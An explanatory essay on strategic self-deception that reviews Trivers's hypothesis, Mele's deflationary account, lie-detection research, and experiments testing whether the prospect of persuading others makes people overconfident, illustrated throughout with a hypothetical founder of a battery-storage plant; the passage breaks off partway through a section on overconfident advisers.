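# Self-deception as a strategy for persuading investors, recruits and regulators

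## What does it mean to deceive oneself in order to persuade others?

Self-deception is holding a belief more favourable than one's evidence warrants, because one wants the belief or has a use for it. Psychologists have long disagreed about what that use is. *Self-deception Beyond Speculation* (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025), a review of the experiments, describes two views. One is that the belief protects a person from threatening news about herself, and the other is that it helps her deceive other people. The second view comes from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that people who must convince others may first convince themselves, because a sincere belief is easier to convey than a lie. Self-deception that arises for this reason is called strategic self-deception. It is relevant to anyone who needs other people's money, labour or permission for a risky undertaking,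 including the heads of companies that build advanced AI, who need all three while people argue over whether the technology could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a founder's company wants to open a large battery-storage plant. An investor, an engineer she hopes to hire, and the official who issues the permit each ask her whether the plant could burn down. She tells all of them that the chance of a serious fire in the first ten years is about 1%. She could have come to give this answer in five ways.

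She may be right, in which case the test data and the record of similar plants support 1%. For the other four, suppose that a careful outsider with no stake, given everything the founder could easily lay hands on, would put the chance at 10%. She may then be honestly mistaken: a supplier gave her a wrong failure rate, and she would have believed it just as readily with nobody to persuade. She may be bluffing, which means that she privately thinks 10%, says 1%, and knows the difference. She may have deceived herself, so that she says 1% and means it, but only because that was the number she wanted or needed. Or the explanation may be selection. The investors who gave the company its first money heard a dozen founders and backed the one who had thought such plants safe since her student days. Nobody's mind changed. (Selection explains why an optimist holds the job. It leaves open how she became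 an optimist, and her old conviction may itself have been sound, mistaken or self-deceived.)

Listeners hear the same sentence in every case, so they need other evidence to tell the cases apart. Ten years without a fire would not show that the founder was right, since a plant with a 10% risk of fire over the decade has a 90% chance of avoiding one. Checking her accuracy requires comparing a series of her forecasts with outcomes, or an independent assessment of her evidence. If she is bluffing, what she says differs from her private belief, meaning what she thinks when the audience she has to persuade will not see her answer. Her notes to a co-founder or the insurance she buys might reveal the difference.

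Honest error and self-deception are hard to tell apart because both are sincere. An honest mistake based on a wrong failure rate should disappear when somebody corrects the rate. A self-deceived person's belief changes when they need to persuade others, even without new evidence, and they scrutinize bad news more than good news. To rule out the possibility that optimists simply sought the persuader's role, one has to know what people believed before they took it, or assign the role at random so that persuaders and others start out alike on average. Experimenters can do this, but nobody randomly assigns founders to companies, so evidence about real leaders is much harder to interpret.

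### The three links

According to the hypothesis of strategic self-deception, the need to persuade shifts a speaker's private belief towards what she has to say, the shifted belief makes her more convincing, and the shift happens *because* it makes her more convincing. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, defend an evolutionary version of this last claim, arguing that self-deception evolved because it helps a deceiver avoid the cues that give conscious deception away.

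Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The founder's belief might drift down to 1% because thoughts of fire keep her awake, or because she feels like a fraud when she says one number and thinks another. In either case, the persuasive advantage would not have caused the shift. Confident speakers might also win over every audience even if the prospect of an audience changes nobody's confidence. Even if the need to persuade shifts belief and belief persuades, the shift could be a by-product of the weeks she spent collecting arguments for the plant's safety, which are the arguments she now remembers.

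To support the causal claim, an experimenter would have to vary how much sincerity helps the speaker persuade. If the audience will only read a number on a printed form, without seeing or hearing the speaker, sincere belief helps little and the shift should shrink. Even that test is limited by an ambiguity in the claim. Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra complain that writers on self-deception use "motivation", "mechanism" and "function" interchangeably, and the word "because" blurs the same distinctions. A habit that evolved because it once helped people to persuade could operate today in settings where it gains them nothing.

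### Overconfident about what?

Most of the experiments measure overconfidence, a word that covers three errors, which Moore and Healy separate in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Suppose a student answers four of ten questions correctly and half her class does better. If she thinks she got six, she has overestimated her score (overestimation). If she thinks she beat three-quarters of the class, she has overrated her rank (overplacement). If she is 90% sure that her score lies between five and seven, but her 90% ranges on such quizzes contain the true score far less than 90% of the time, she is too certain that her judgement is accurate (overprecision). Moore and Healy report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the right answer less than half the time.

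A person can make one of these errors and the opposite of another, even when reasoning honestly. Someone might expect to score five on a quiz, find it very hard and score two, with only a vague sense of how she did. A sensible estimate of her score is a weighted average of what she expected and what she sensed. If her expectation gets a weight of one-third, the estimate is (1/3 × 5) + (2/3 × 2) = 3, so she overestimates her score by a point without any wishful thinking. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, say at four, although they also averaged two. She therefore underrates her rank while overestimating her score. On an easy quiz, the same reasoning would lead her to underestimate her score and overrate her rank.

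So a gap between belief and performance does not by itself show self-deception. An experiment also needs a comparison group that did the same task without having to persuade anyone. Which error the experiment measures matters too. The founder overestimates her chance of success when she puts it at 1%, and if she is sure of that figure, she is also overprecise. A finding about how people rank themselves on a test does not apply to either error without further argument.

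### Paying for an honest answer

People who are asked how confident they are have nothing at stake in answering accurately, and they may use the answer to impress. Studies show that people who express more confidence seem more impressive, but *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, by van der Weele and Schwardmann, points out that these people may be knowingly exaggerating. Van der Weele and Schwardmann therefore had subjects bet on their own performance and kept the answers confidential. Economists call this method incentivised belief elicitation. They ask for a probability and set the payment so that the most profitable answer is what the subject actually believes.

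In the main study of *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave people an intelligence test and told a random half that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. They then asked everyone how likely it was that they ranked in the top two of their group of four. Because this question is about rank, it measures overplacement. Each subject named the probability P at which a lottery that pays €3 with chance P seemed as good to her as a bet that pays €3 if she is in the top two. The computer then drew a probability at random. If it was above her P, she played the lottery with that chance of winning, and if it was below, she kept the bet on herself.

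Suppose that she truly believes her chance is 60%.

- **She says 80%.** If the computer draws 70%, she keeps the bet on herself, which she thinks wins 60% of the time, and misses a lottery that wins 70% of the time.
- **She says 40%.** If the computer draws 50%, she gets a lottery that wins half the time and gives up a bet that she values at 60%.
- **She says 60%.** Whatever the draw, she gets the gamble that she herself thinks better.

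An honest report never gives her a lower chance of the prize than a false one, and sometimes gives her a higher chance, whether or not she likes taking risks. But a small untruth lowers her chance very little. If all draws are equally likely, overstating by 20 percentage points lowers it by 2 points on average, which is worth six cents.

Other motives can easily outweigh six cents. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli's *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that under a rule of this kind, people reported beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones because they liked having the prize depend on themselves. Such non-monetary motives accounted for at least 68% of what would otherwise have looked like overconfidence. Some people also fail to see that honesty pays. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared two versions of such a rule and found that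 one gave clearly more accurate answers when the sample included enough of these people. Schwardmann and van der Weele spent fifteen minutes explaining their rule and started only when every subject had answered four control questions correctly.

These doubts mainly concern the *level* of confidence. They apply less to a comparison between two randomly chosen groups, since a taste for betting on oneself should inflate measured confidence equally in both. The comparison would mislead only if the prospect of persuading someone strengthened that taste.

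### What an instrumental variable does

Experimenters can test whether the need to persuade changes people's beliefs by randomly assigning some of them to persuade others. It is harder to test whether believing a claim makes someone more persuasive, because experimenters cannot simply assign beliefs. Comparing confident speakers with doubtful ones would not isolate the effect of belief, because confident speakers may also be better looking or more outgoing, or may have become confident because people tend to believe them.

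An instrumental variable avoids this problem. It is something outside the speaker's control that changes her belief and can affect her audience only through that belief. Schwardmann and van der Weele showed each contestant a coloured ball from a virtual urn before the persuading began. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red for those in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for the rest. A black ball was therefore good but unreliable evidence of being in the top two. A contestant who starts out 60% confident of being there and follows the rules of probability rises to 82% after a black ball and falls to 33% after a red one. Two people who performed equally well can therefore enter the same interview with very different beliefs by chance.

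Suppose, with invented figures, that among equal performers a lucky ball raises private confidence by 40 points and listeners' ratings by 10. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of confidence on ratings, a quarter of a point for each point of confidence. This estimate is wrong if the ball also affects ratings in another way, for instance if contestants can tell listeners its colour. The experimenters therefore let contestants say only one set sentence, in which they filled in a probability.

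### One mind as deceiver and deceived

The phrase "she deceived herself" has troubled philosophers because, when one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that two paradoxes follow if the deceiver and the victim are the same person. A founder who deceived herself about the safety of her plant would have to believe both that it is dangerous and that it is safe. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself without noticing the plan.

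Some philosophers explain self-deception by dividing the mind over time. For example, an official might destroy the records of his crime, plant false ones, forget having done so, and a year later sincerely believe the false records. This is possible, but most self-deception doesn't take that long or involve forged records. Other philosophers place the deceiver in a part of the mind hidden from the rest, which raises other puzzles.

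The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a deflationary answer, one that makes self-deception less mysterious. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that a person deceives herself when a wish biases how she handles evidence and leads her to a false belief, even though the evidence she has points the other way. She need never have believed the truth or intended to deceive herself, so deception between two people is the wrong model. The founder, for example, blames a failed fire test on the test rig, dwells on the tests that went well, and calls the consultant who likes the design. Mele adds that a person who gathers evidence this selectively can end up with evidence that really does favour her view, and he still counts her as self-deceived. Her belief must therefore also be judged against evidence she could easily have found.

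His best illustration is an experiment in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda had 161 students read an article alleging that caffeine caused a breast disease in women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, while consumption made much less difference among men. When the alleged danger was modest, the gap among the women disappeared. Nothing in the result requires that the women secretly planned to deceive themselves.

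Critics of the deflationary view ask why strong wishes bias belief on some occasions and not on others. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, draws on a theory of hypothesis testing in which people demand less evidence for a belief when wrongly rejecting it would be worse for them than wrongly accepting it. The psychologist Albert Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, objects instead to the use of the term, which he reserves for people who keep themselves uninformed about what they do not want to know. He calls slanted processing "self-bias". This is largely a disagreement about terminology, since a founder who slants her evidence ends up believing the 1% figure she gives the investor, whichever term is used.

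Mele's account drops Trivers's assumption that the self-deceiver keeps the truth in the unconscious, which changes the hypothesis about persuasion. Mele replies that an unconscious true belief would not help a deceiver and might even cause the sweating and shifty eyes that expose liars. A founder who believes in her 1%, with no unconscious belief in 10%, would have less to give away.

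## Why would a believer persuade better than a liar?

Robert Trivers first published the idea in 1976, in his foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins's book on evolution. He reasoned that because animals deceive one another, natural selection favours those that can spot deception. It therefore also favours deceivers who hide some facts and motives from themselves, because they are less likely to give themselves away through "the subtle signs of self-knowledge".

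In *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, Trivers told Cook that he had been reading Darwin while a friend training as a psychoanalyst read Freud and talked constantly about denial and repression. Some of it sounded loony to Trivers, but he knew from everyday life that denial was powerful, and he could not see how it had evolved. Why would natural selection produce such good eyes and ears and then distort what reaches the conscious mind?

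The foreword offered no evidence for Trivers's answer. In 2011 he and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea into a full theory, in a journal that prints major articles with critics' commentaries and a reply.

### Four advantages

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that self-deception spares people the signs and mental effort of lying and some of the punishment for it, and lets them show more confidence than they should have.

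A founder who tells the official that the figure is 1% but privately thinks it is 10% may worry about being caught. Worry can raise the pitch of her voice, and trying to control herself may make her seem stiff. A founder who believes the 1% has no lie to worry about. She may still be nervous because she needs the permit, but an honest founder would be nervous too.

Lying also takes effort. The bluffing founder has to remember the 10% figure to avoid revealing it, while answering as someone who believed 1% would. If the official asks why she bought so much fire insurance, she must invent a reason that fits the 1% figure, her documents and whatever she told the investor last week. In an experiment that Trivers described to Cook, an experimenter told children not to peek into a box and left the room. Most peeked, and most then denied it. Especially bright children lied every time, and slow ones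 65% of the time. This is consistent with lying taking mental capacity, although the bright children may have understood better what they could gain by lying.

If the plant burns down, the investors will ask whether the founder knew it was unsafe. People punish liars even when it costs them money. In a study by Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), which von Hippel and Trivers cite, one person proposed how to split a sum and the other either accepted or left both with nothing. People who learned that a proposer had lied to them rejected her later offers more often than similar offers from truthful proposers. An honest mistake usually provokes less anger than a lie, and the law often treats it more leniently. A self-deceived founder may get the same leniency, unless her investors think she should have known better.

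Confidence can help a person persuade whether or not she is telling a particular lie, and someone who overrates herself can show it without acting. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the psychologist Cameron Anderson showed in 2012 that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher status. But people can also exaggerate knowingly, so self-deception helps here only if bluffing is harder, riskier or less convincing than belief, which is disputed.

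### How people keep the truth from themselves

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that people deceive themselves in much the same ways as they deceive others, by leaving things out, slanting them or misremembering them. Several of the experiments they cite show this.

Ditto and Lopez (1992) had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly revealed an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who thought this was bad news watched the strip longer and repeated the test more often than students who thought it was good news. People also interpret what they read to suit their views. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found more fault with the study it disliked and came away more convinced of its own view. People can distort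 their memories too. Conway and Ross (1984) found that students whose study-skills course had not improved their grades remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time.

In some of these cases, the person never learns the truth. A founder who stops reading fire reports after three good ones doesn't have to hide the fourth from herself. But von Hippel and Trivers also think that people sometimes store the truth outside awareness. They point to differences between conscious and unconscious memories and attitudes, and between automatic and controlled mental processes. One study they cite is *Forgotten but not gone* (2008), in which Green, Sedikides and Gregg found that people were poor at recalling threatening feedback about themselves but had no such trouble recognising it when they saw it again, which means it was still in memory.

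Such an arrangement could be useful, because a founder who forgot the 10% risk only while she had an audience could sell the plant as a 1% risk and afterwards install the sprinklers that a 10% risk calls for. Green and colleagues found that people can store what they fail to recall, but did not show that they recall it once the audience has gone.

### Can listeners spot a liar?

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) replied to the commentaries on their theory in *Reflections on self-deception*. They sorted the critics' points into ten questions and concluded that none called for major changes to the theory. One question was how well people detect deception, which matters because liars gain little by believing their own claims if listeners rarely notice lies.

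The best-known figures come from Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), which pooled experiments involving 24,483 judges. Without special training or equipment, these judges told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. One of the commentaries, *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, accordingly objects that von Hippel and Trivers lack evidence that people are good at detecting lies.

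Listeners recognised 47% of lies, so they believed the other 53%, compared with 61% of truths. If a self-deceived founder comes across exactly as an honest one does, believing her own figure raises her chance of being believed by roughly 8 percentage points, which would win over eight more investors in every hundred she pitches to. Natural selection can act on much smaller advantages over many generations, provided that the false beliefs do not do more harm than good.

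Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies. A student who lies to a stranger about whether she enjoyed a film loses nothing if the stranger catches her, so she has little reason to be nervous. The stranger does not know how she usually behaves and often cannot question her.

The evidence on stakes only partly supports this reply. In *Cues to Deception* (2003), another review that von Hippel and Trivers cite, DePaulo and colleagues found that the signs of lying were mostly faint, but were stronger when people badly wanted the lie to succeed and when they lied about their own wrongdoing. However, Bond and DePaulo found that people who are eager to be believed look more deceptive even when they tell the truth. A founder who had deceived herself would therefore still look more deceptive when the stakes were high.

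Questioning seems to help listeners much more. Hartwig and colleagues (2006), whom von Hippel and Trivers cite in their reply, taught trainee police officers to hold back what they knew until the suspect had given an account. The trained interviewers judged about 85% of suspects correctly, while untrained interviewers judged 56% correctly. But they caught liars largely because the liars' accounts contradicted the evidence. A founder who has sincerely forgotten a failed fire test would also contradict the evidence, so self-deception cannot always evade skilled questioning.

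Experiments can help settle this dispute. Researchers can train some listeners to spot lies, as Schwardmann and van der Weele did in part of their 2019 study, or let them question the speaker, and then see whether sincerity then helps the speaker more.

### Audiences that check

*The evolutionary route to self-deception*, a commentary, points out that listeners can also ignore the speaker's manner and check what she says. In everyday life, people usually seem to uncover lies this way. *How People Really Detect Lies* (Park et al., 2002) asked students to describe a lie they had discovered. Most had relied on what other people told them, on physical evidence or on a confession, and few had relied only on how the liar behaved while lying.

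This kind of checking can expose a false claim even when the speaker is sincere. If strategic self-deception exists, it should therefore occur mainly where checking is difficult, as with forecasts, personal ability and the risk of rare accidents. The official can count the founder's sprinklers but cannot look up whether the chance of fire is 1% or 10%. An experimenter could test this by telling some speakers that the audience will see the correct answer afterwards. Those speakers' beliefs should shift less than the beliefs of speakers who are not told this.

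Von Hippel and Trivers can still point out that sincere people are punished less than liars when a check proves them wrong. But being wrong has other consequences. Hugo Mercier argues in his commentary, *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?*, that biased beliefs can make it harder to get a message across. An investor who has caught the founder in three sincere mistakes may stop relying on her figures without resenting her.

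### Comfort and motivation

Perhaps people deceive themselves for their own sake. Overrating themselves may protect their self-esteem, underestimating a danger reduces their anxiety, and overestimating their chances may make them work harder.

Scientific American gives an evolutionary argument against two of these explanations. Feeling good does not by itself help anyone survive or reproduce. If people needed more motivation, natural selection could have made them more motivated without distorting their view of reality. For instance, the founder could decide that the plant is worth building even at 10% and work just as hard on it.

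The argument about motivation is stronger than the argument about feeling good. Von Hippel and Trivers cite a study by Cohen and colleagues (2006), who exposed volunteers to viruses and found that those with a more positive emotional style were less likely to fall ill. Emotional style was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the volunteers may explain the result, but the finding makes it hard to dismiss good feelings as biologically irrelevant.

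Another experiment that von Hippel and Trivers cite fits the self-esteem account better than their own. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) found that people were more open to evidence against their views on the death penalty after an exercise that affirmed another source of their self-worth. If people distort evidence to feel secure, they should do so less when they already feel secure. But the exercise doesn't reduce their need to persuade others, so it is less clear why it would weaken a bias that exists for that purpose.

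Murphy, Barlow and von Hippel (2018) compared the explanations in *A Longitudinal Test of Three Theories of Overconfidence*. Scientific American reports that they followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years and found that overconfidence about sport or schoolwork predicted neither better mental health nor better performance. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, while those who overrated their intelligence did not. This favours a social explanation, but only for overconfidence about athletic ability. The study was observational, so the boys who overrated themselves at sport may have become popular for other reasons.

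Other findings suggest that overrating oneself can put people off. Colvin, Block and Funder (1995) found that people who described themselves more favourably than others described them had poorer social skills, both five years before and five years after the assessment. Overconfidence may therefore work better on people who will meet the speaker only once than on people who know her well.

Random assignment can test these rival accounts much better. If people randomly assigned to expect to persuade somebody become more confident than people who are not, a general wish to feel clever cannot explain the difference. Anxiety is harder to rule out, because expecting an audience may make people nervous, and they may reassure themselves with a flattering belief that doesn't make them more persuasive.

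### By-products and hidden truths

Mercier attributes these biases to people's tendencies to think well of themselves and to reason mostly by looking for support for what they already think, and to their limited access to their own minds. He suggests that the biases did not evolve for self-deception. On this view, the founder ends up convinced by the arguments she collects for her plant, and any gain in persuasiveness is a side effect.

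Experimenters can partly test whether people deceive themselves in order to persuade others by measuring their beliefs after they learn which case they must make but before they prepare it. If their beliefs have already shifted, collecting arguments is unlikely to be the cause, unless people start doing so silently at once. Experiments on people alive today can show at most that self-deception still responds to the need to persuade, and can't show directly why it spread among their ancestors.

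Other critics say that most of the evidence shows bias rather than self-deception. Under a strict definition from Gur and Sackeim (1979), a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs and has a motive for being unaware of one of them. Gur and Sackeim tested for this by playing people recordings of voices, including their own. Some people failed to identify their own voice even though changes in their skin's sweat showed that they reacted to it. It is doubtful that a skin reaction amounts to a belief, and Mele, for one, questions it. Students who retest their saliva or find fault with a study don't meet the strict definition, since nothing indicates that they secretly know the truth.

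Von Hippel and Trivers answer that self-deception does not require two beliefs, and that a person who favours welcome information can deceive herself without learning the truth. They are right if self-deception is defined by comparing belief with evidence. But then they cannot cite every case of biased reading as evidence that people hide truths from themselves. The theory does not need hidden truths either, and as Mele argued, they would not help a deceiver.

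Robert Kurzban's commentary offers another way to remove the paradox. He doubts that there is a single self to deceive. If the mind consists of many specialised systems, one that deals with other people could hold a false but useful belief while another that guides action holds a true one. The founder might then sincerely tell everybody that the plant is safe, yet choose an office on the far side of the site.

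The commentary *Get thee to a laboratory* calls for direct tests of the theory and raises what may be the most serious challenge to it, that a speaker might simply be indifferent to the truth. Suppose the founder says 1% because investors like to hear it, and never asks herself whether it is true. She has no second figure to remember and no sense of lying, so she should have much of the believer's ease without believing anything false. It is then unclear why people would go to the trouble of deceiving themselves.

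Paying for accurate answers can help distinguish an indifferent founder from a self-deceived one. If an indifferent founder has never thought about the risk, an offer of money for an accurate private estimate gives her a reason to. She should look at her evidence and say something near 10%, while a self-deceived founder should still say something near 1%.

### Beliefs as signals

Some philosophers have since widened the idea, so that beliefs can serve a social purpose without helping anyone tell a particular lie. In *Beliefs as Signals* (2017), Eric Funkhouser argues that people use beliefs to guide their actions, but that some beliefs also work as signals because other people can infer them from what the believer says and does. In *Is self-deception an effective non-cooperative strategy?* (2017), he grants that Trivers explained some self-deception but denies that deceiving others is usually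 its main purpose. For example, a patient who cannot face a diagnosis may also mislead her family, but only as a side effect.

Daniel Williams, in *Socially Adaptive Belief* (2021), proposes that people unconsciously form some beliefs according to how others will reward or punish them for holding those beliefs. Such beliefs need not harm the audience. An engineer thinking of leaving a secure job may want to know whether the founder will stay when things go wrong. The founder's faith in the plant, even if exaggerated, is evidence that she will, so he might prefer an overconfident founder to an accurate one.

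On this view, it also matters less that strangers are poor at spotting lies. An engineer who works beside the founder for a year sees where she puts her savings and how she reacts to a failed test, and it is much harder to bluff for a year than for one interview. But a belief that signals commitment to colleagues need not shift whenever the founder has someone to persuade. The permit official, for example, is concerned with fires, not her loyalty. If her private estimate falls towards 1% because she is about to meet him, Trivers's original explanation fits better than a wish to belong.

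## Do people become overconfident when they are paid to persuade?

In the main study of *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested 288 people in a Munich laboratory to see whether the prospect of persuading somebody makes people more confident.

Subjects had ten minutes to solve 15 reasoning puzzles, each a visual pattern with a missing piece. They gained two points for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong or missing answer. The computer put subjects into anonymous groups of four, and the two best scorers in each group earned €2. Nobody learned their result until the end.

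The experimenters then told half of the subjects, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in brief face-to-face meetings that they had done well on the test. The other half, the controls, would later play the employers but did not yet know about the meetings. Every subject then reported how likely she thought she was to be in the top two of her group. The experimenters paid for these answers under the betting rule described earlier and stressed that no other subject would see them.

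### A gap of four points

Contestants put their chance of being in the top two of four at 62.0% on average, and controls put theirs at 57.8%. The average should have been 50%, so controls overrated their chance by about 8 percentage points and contestants by 12. The prospect of persuading someone therefore increased overplacement by about half. The gap of 4.2 points is still modest compared with the ordinary variation among people. It equals 0.23 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen contestant would be more confident than a randomly chosen control about 56% of the time.

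The statistical evidence from this first experiment is weak. If the meetings had no effect on confidence, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 4.9% of such experiments, just under the usual limit of 5%. The result's significance also depends on one control, who reported a 5% chance of being in the top two. Without this person, the gap shrinks only to about 3.8 points but is no longer significant at the 5% level. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that this control was in fact not in the top two, and that if Trivers is right, such realism should be rarer among people who expect to persuade. That is a good reason to keep the person in the sample, but the result is still fragile.

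Schwardmann and van der Weele added 96 subjects to their original 192 because a referee had asked for a robustness check. They report that the first 192 had already shown every result, so they did not need the extra subjects to reach significance. Among people with the same test score, contestants were still about 4 points more confident, so better scores alone do not explain their higher confidence.

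The best answer to these doubts is a follow-up experiment with 400 more subjects. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading put their chance at 60.8%, compared with 54.4% for controls. A gap that large would arise by luck alone less than 1% of the time. With both samples pooled, the 95% interval for the effect was 3 to 9 percentage points. Because the follow-up used the same laboratory and subject pool, it is better evidence that the first result was not a fluke than that it would hold elsewhere.

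Contestants reported these beliefs before meeting an employer or making any claim, which counts against Mercier's suggestion that people are convinced by the arguments they collect.

### Other reasons to feel confident

In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for three reasons unrelated to persuasion that a contestant might become more confident. She might want to avoid guilt, since she isn't lying when she says she did well if she believes it. She might enjoy looking forward to the prize, which is more pleasant if she expects to win. Or she might want to seem consistent to the experimenter, and so tell the computer 80% because she knows she will soon tell an employer 80%.

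They found no evidence for any of these motives, although a test can easily miss an effect of only a few points. They also paid subjects to guess whether the more confident contestants in the main experiment had received better evaluations. People who think confidence leads to better evaluations have more reason to deceive themselves, and the answers gave suggestive evidence that a wish to persuade contributed to overconfidence.

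The wish to seem consistent is the most serious rival explanation, because a contestant who acts on it has not deceived herself. She is bluffing to the computer as well as to the employer, and the payment rule does little to stop her. Overstating her belief by 4 points costs her about a quarter of a cent on average. If one contestant in five overstated by 20 points and everyone else was honest, that would produce nearly the whole gap and cost each bluffer six cents. The case against bluffing rests less on the payment rule than on the promise of confidentiality and the failure to find a consistency motive.

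There is also some evidence that people expect sincerity to help them persuade. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had people record true and false video messages about news events. The speakers wrongly expected listeners to find their true messages more believable. Even with a financial incentive to lie, most speakers who had to persuade listeners told the truth, whereas most who did not have to persuade them lied. Someone who thinks this way and wants to make a flattering claim has a motive to believe it first, whether or not believing it will make her more convincing.

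### Writing the essay first

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), who include von Hippel, created the need to persuade in a different way. They had everyone do the same two tasks but varied the order, and they registered the design and their hypotheses in advance. Their working paper, *Strategically delusional*, became a journal article in 2020.

In one experiment, 600 Americans recruited online had 15 seconds to answer each of 30 general-knowledge questions. In the accuracy task, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and what percentage of the other participants they had beaten, and the most accurate estimates earned up to $2 each. In the persuasion task, they wrote a short essay to convince reviewers that they had done well. Five reviewers read each essay, and the highest-rated writers earned similar prizes. Half of the participants did the accuracy task first,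 and the rest wrote the essay first. They didn't know what the second task would be until they had finished the first.

All participants were paid for accurate estimates of their scores, but half had already written an essay to persuade somebody. Relative to their true scores, this half gave estimates that were 0.82 questions higher than the other half's. If they had only been bluffing in their essays, they should have dropped the exaggeration once they were paid for accuracy, and the two groups should have been equally confident.

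That figure is easy to misread because both groups underestimated their scores. Participants answered about 24 questions correctly on average. Those who did the accuracy task first guessed 1.42 too few, and those who wrote the essay first guessed 0.60 too few. Both groups overrated their rank, as Moore and Healy's account predicts for an easy quiz. The accuracy-first group overrated it by 19 percentage points and the essay-first group by 23. The essay-first group therefore had more flattering beliefs on both measures, but was further from the truth only on rank.

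Another weakness of the design is that the essay writers gave their estimates after spending several minutes arguing that they had done well. Either the arguing or the expectation of persuading someone could have raised their confidence. The Munich experiment avoids this problem.

Arguing could make people overconfident through memory alone. To write her essay, a participant has to think of the questions she knew, and those questions then come to mind when she estimates her score. In *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, Conlon (2024) gave people a set of experiences and randomly assigned them to talk about either those that reflected well on them or those that reflected badly. What they talked about strongly affected which experiences they could recall a week later. When Conlon then paid them for accurate beliefs about the whole set, they treated the experiences they remembered as representative.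 People who had rehearsed flattering experiences could therefore become overconfident without wanting to deceive anyone, because they didn't realize how rehearsal had affected their memory.

Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, tested the two explanations using beliefs about social issues. They paid some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a position, and paid others only to summarise the arguments on one side. If summarising moves beliefs as much as persuading does, the shift does not require an audience. Their conclusion is the title of the published article, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025). The experiment concerns public questions rather than a person's own ability. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues reanalysed data on debaters who moved towards randomly assigned positions and found that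 the result held, so the shift seems robust on such questions.

### Choosing one's own feedback

Soldà and colleagues also wanted to know how people keep a flattering belief. Before the first task, a third of the online participants got no information about their answers. Another third saw whether they had correctly answered ten questions that the researchers had picked to match the difficulty of the whole quiz. The last third chose which ten questions to check.

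Among people who chose questions, those about to write the essay saw that they had answered 79.7% of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67.4% for those about to estimate their scores. They chose before writing anything, so the effort of arguing cannot explain the difference.

In the online data, the essay writers got almost exactly the same share of answers right on the questions they checked as on the whole quiz. Their choices were as representative as a random sample, so there is no sign here that they picked questions that would flatter them. The other group chose unusually, picking questions on which it had done about 12 points worse than on the quiz overall.

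Checking the answers she is unsure of is a sensible strategy for a participant who wants to estimate her score accurately. Suppose she is sure of 20 answers and unsure of 10. Checking ten of the sure ones would tell her almost nothing. If she checks the ten unsure ones and finds that four were correct, she can conclude that she got about 24 of the 30. Only 40% of the answers she checked were correct, but her estimate is very close to her actual score of 80%. People who expected to write an essay were less likely to check the answers they doubted, which is a milder failing than seeking out good news.

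In a second study, 100 students in an Australian laboratory chose their own feedback, and the essay writers did seek out good news. The questions they checked were about 12 points more flattering than their overall results, while those the accuracy group checked were about 5 points less flattering.

Even this choice has an innocent explanation. A writer with a realistic view of her score might check her best answers so she can tell the reviewers about them, just as a founder who privately expects trouble might collect her best test results for a pitch. Checking them is part of self-deception only if she then treats them as typical of all her answers.

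Soldà and colleagues tried to show that participants did so by using the order of the tasks as an instrumental variable for feedback. They found that each additional 10 percentage points of correct answers in the feedback raised people's estimates by about 1.3 questions. This method assumes that the order affected beliefs only through feedback, which the researchers call a restrictive assumption. Writing an essay about one's success could easily violate it.

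They had also predicted that the effect on confidence would grow as people got more freedom to choose their information. The gap between essay writers and the accuracy group was 0.61 questions with no feedback, 0.67 with preselected feedback and 1.18 with self-chosen feedback. The gaps grew as predicted, but the differences among them were not significant, so the study did not clearly show that freedom to choose feedback makes people more overconfident.

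The laboratory results were mixed too. Relative to their true scores, the essay writers' estimates were 2.8 questions higher than the accuracy group's, a large and significant difference. The estimates themselves differed by only 1.7 questions, which was not significant, and the other 1.1 arose because the essay writers happened to score lower. Measuring estimates relative to scores is still defensible, because adjusting for people's scores gives much the same figure of 2.8. The essay writers also claimed to have beaten 66% of the others, against 59% in the accuracy group, but with 50 people in each group, neither this difference nor the difference in overplacement was significant.

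### Advisers who know they are exaggerating

The main evidence against self-deception comes from Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021), which reports four experiments and a survey on people who give advice. Van Zant measured overprecision as the confidence a person expressed beyond what their accuracy would predict.

In the first experiment, 216 people recruited online made predictions about ten stocks. For each stock, they saw a year of monthly prices, predicted whether the next price would be above or below a reference value, and stated their chance of being right, from 50% to 100%. Half were advisers. After each prediction, a partner with less information supposedly saw the adviser's confidence but not her prediction, and decided whether to pay for the prediction. Each time the partner paid, the adviser earned a ticket in a $50 raffle. The other half made the same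 predictions in private.

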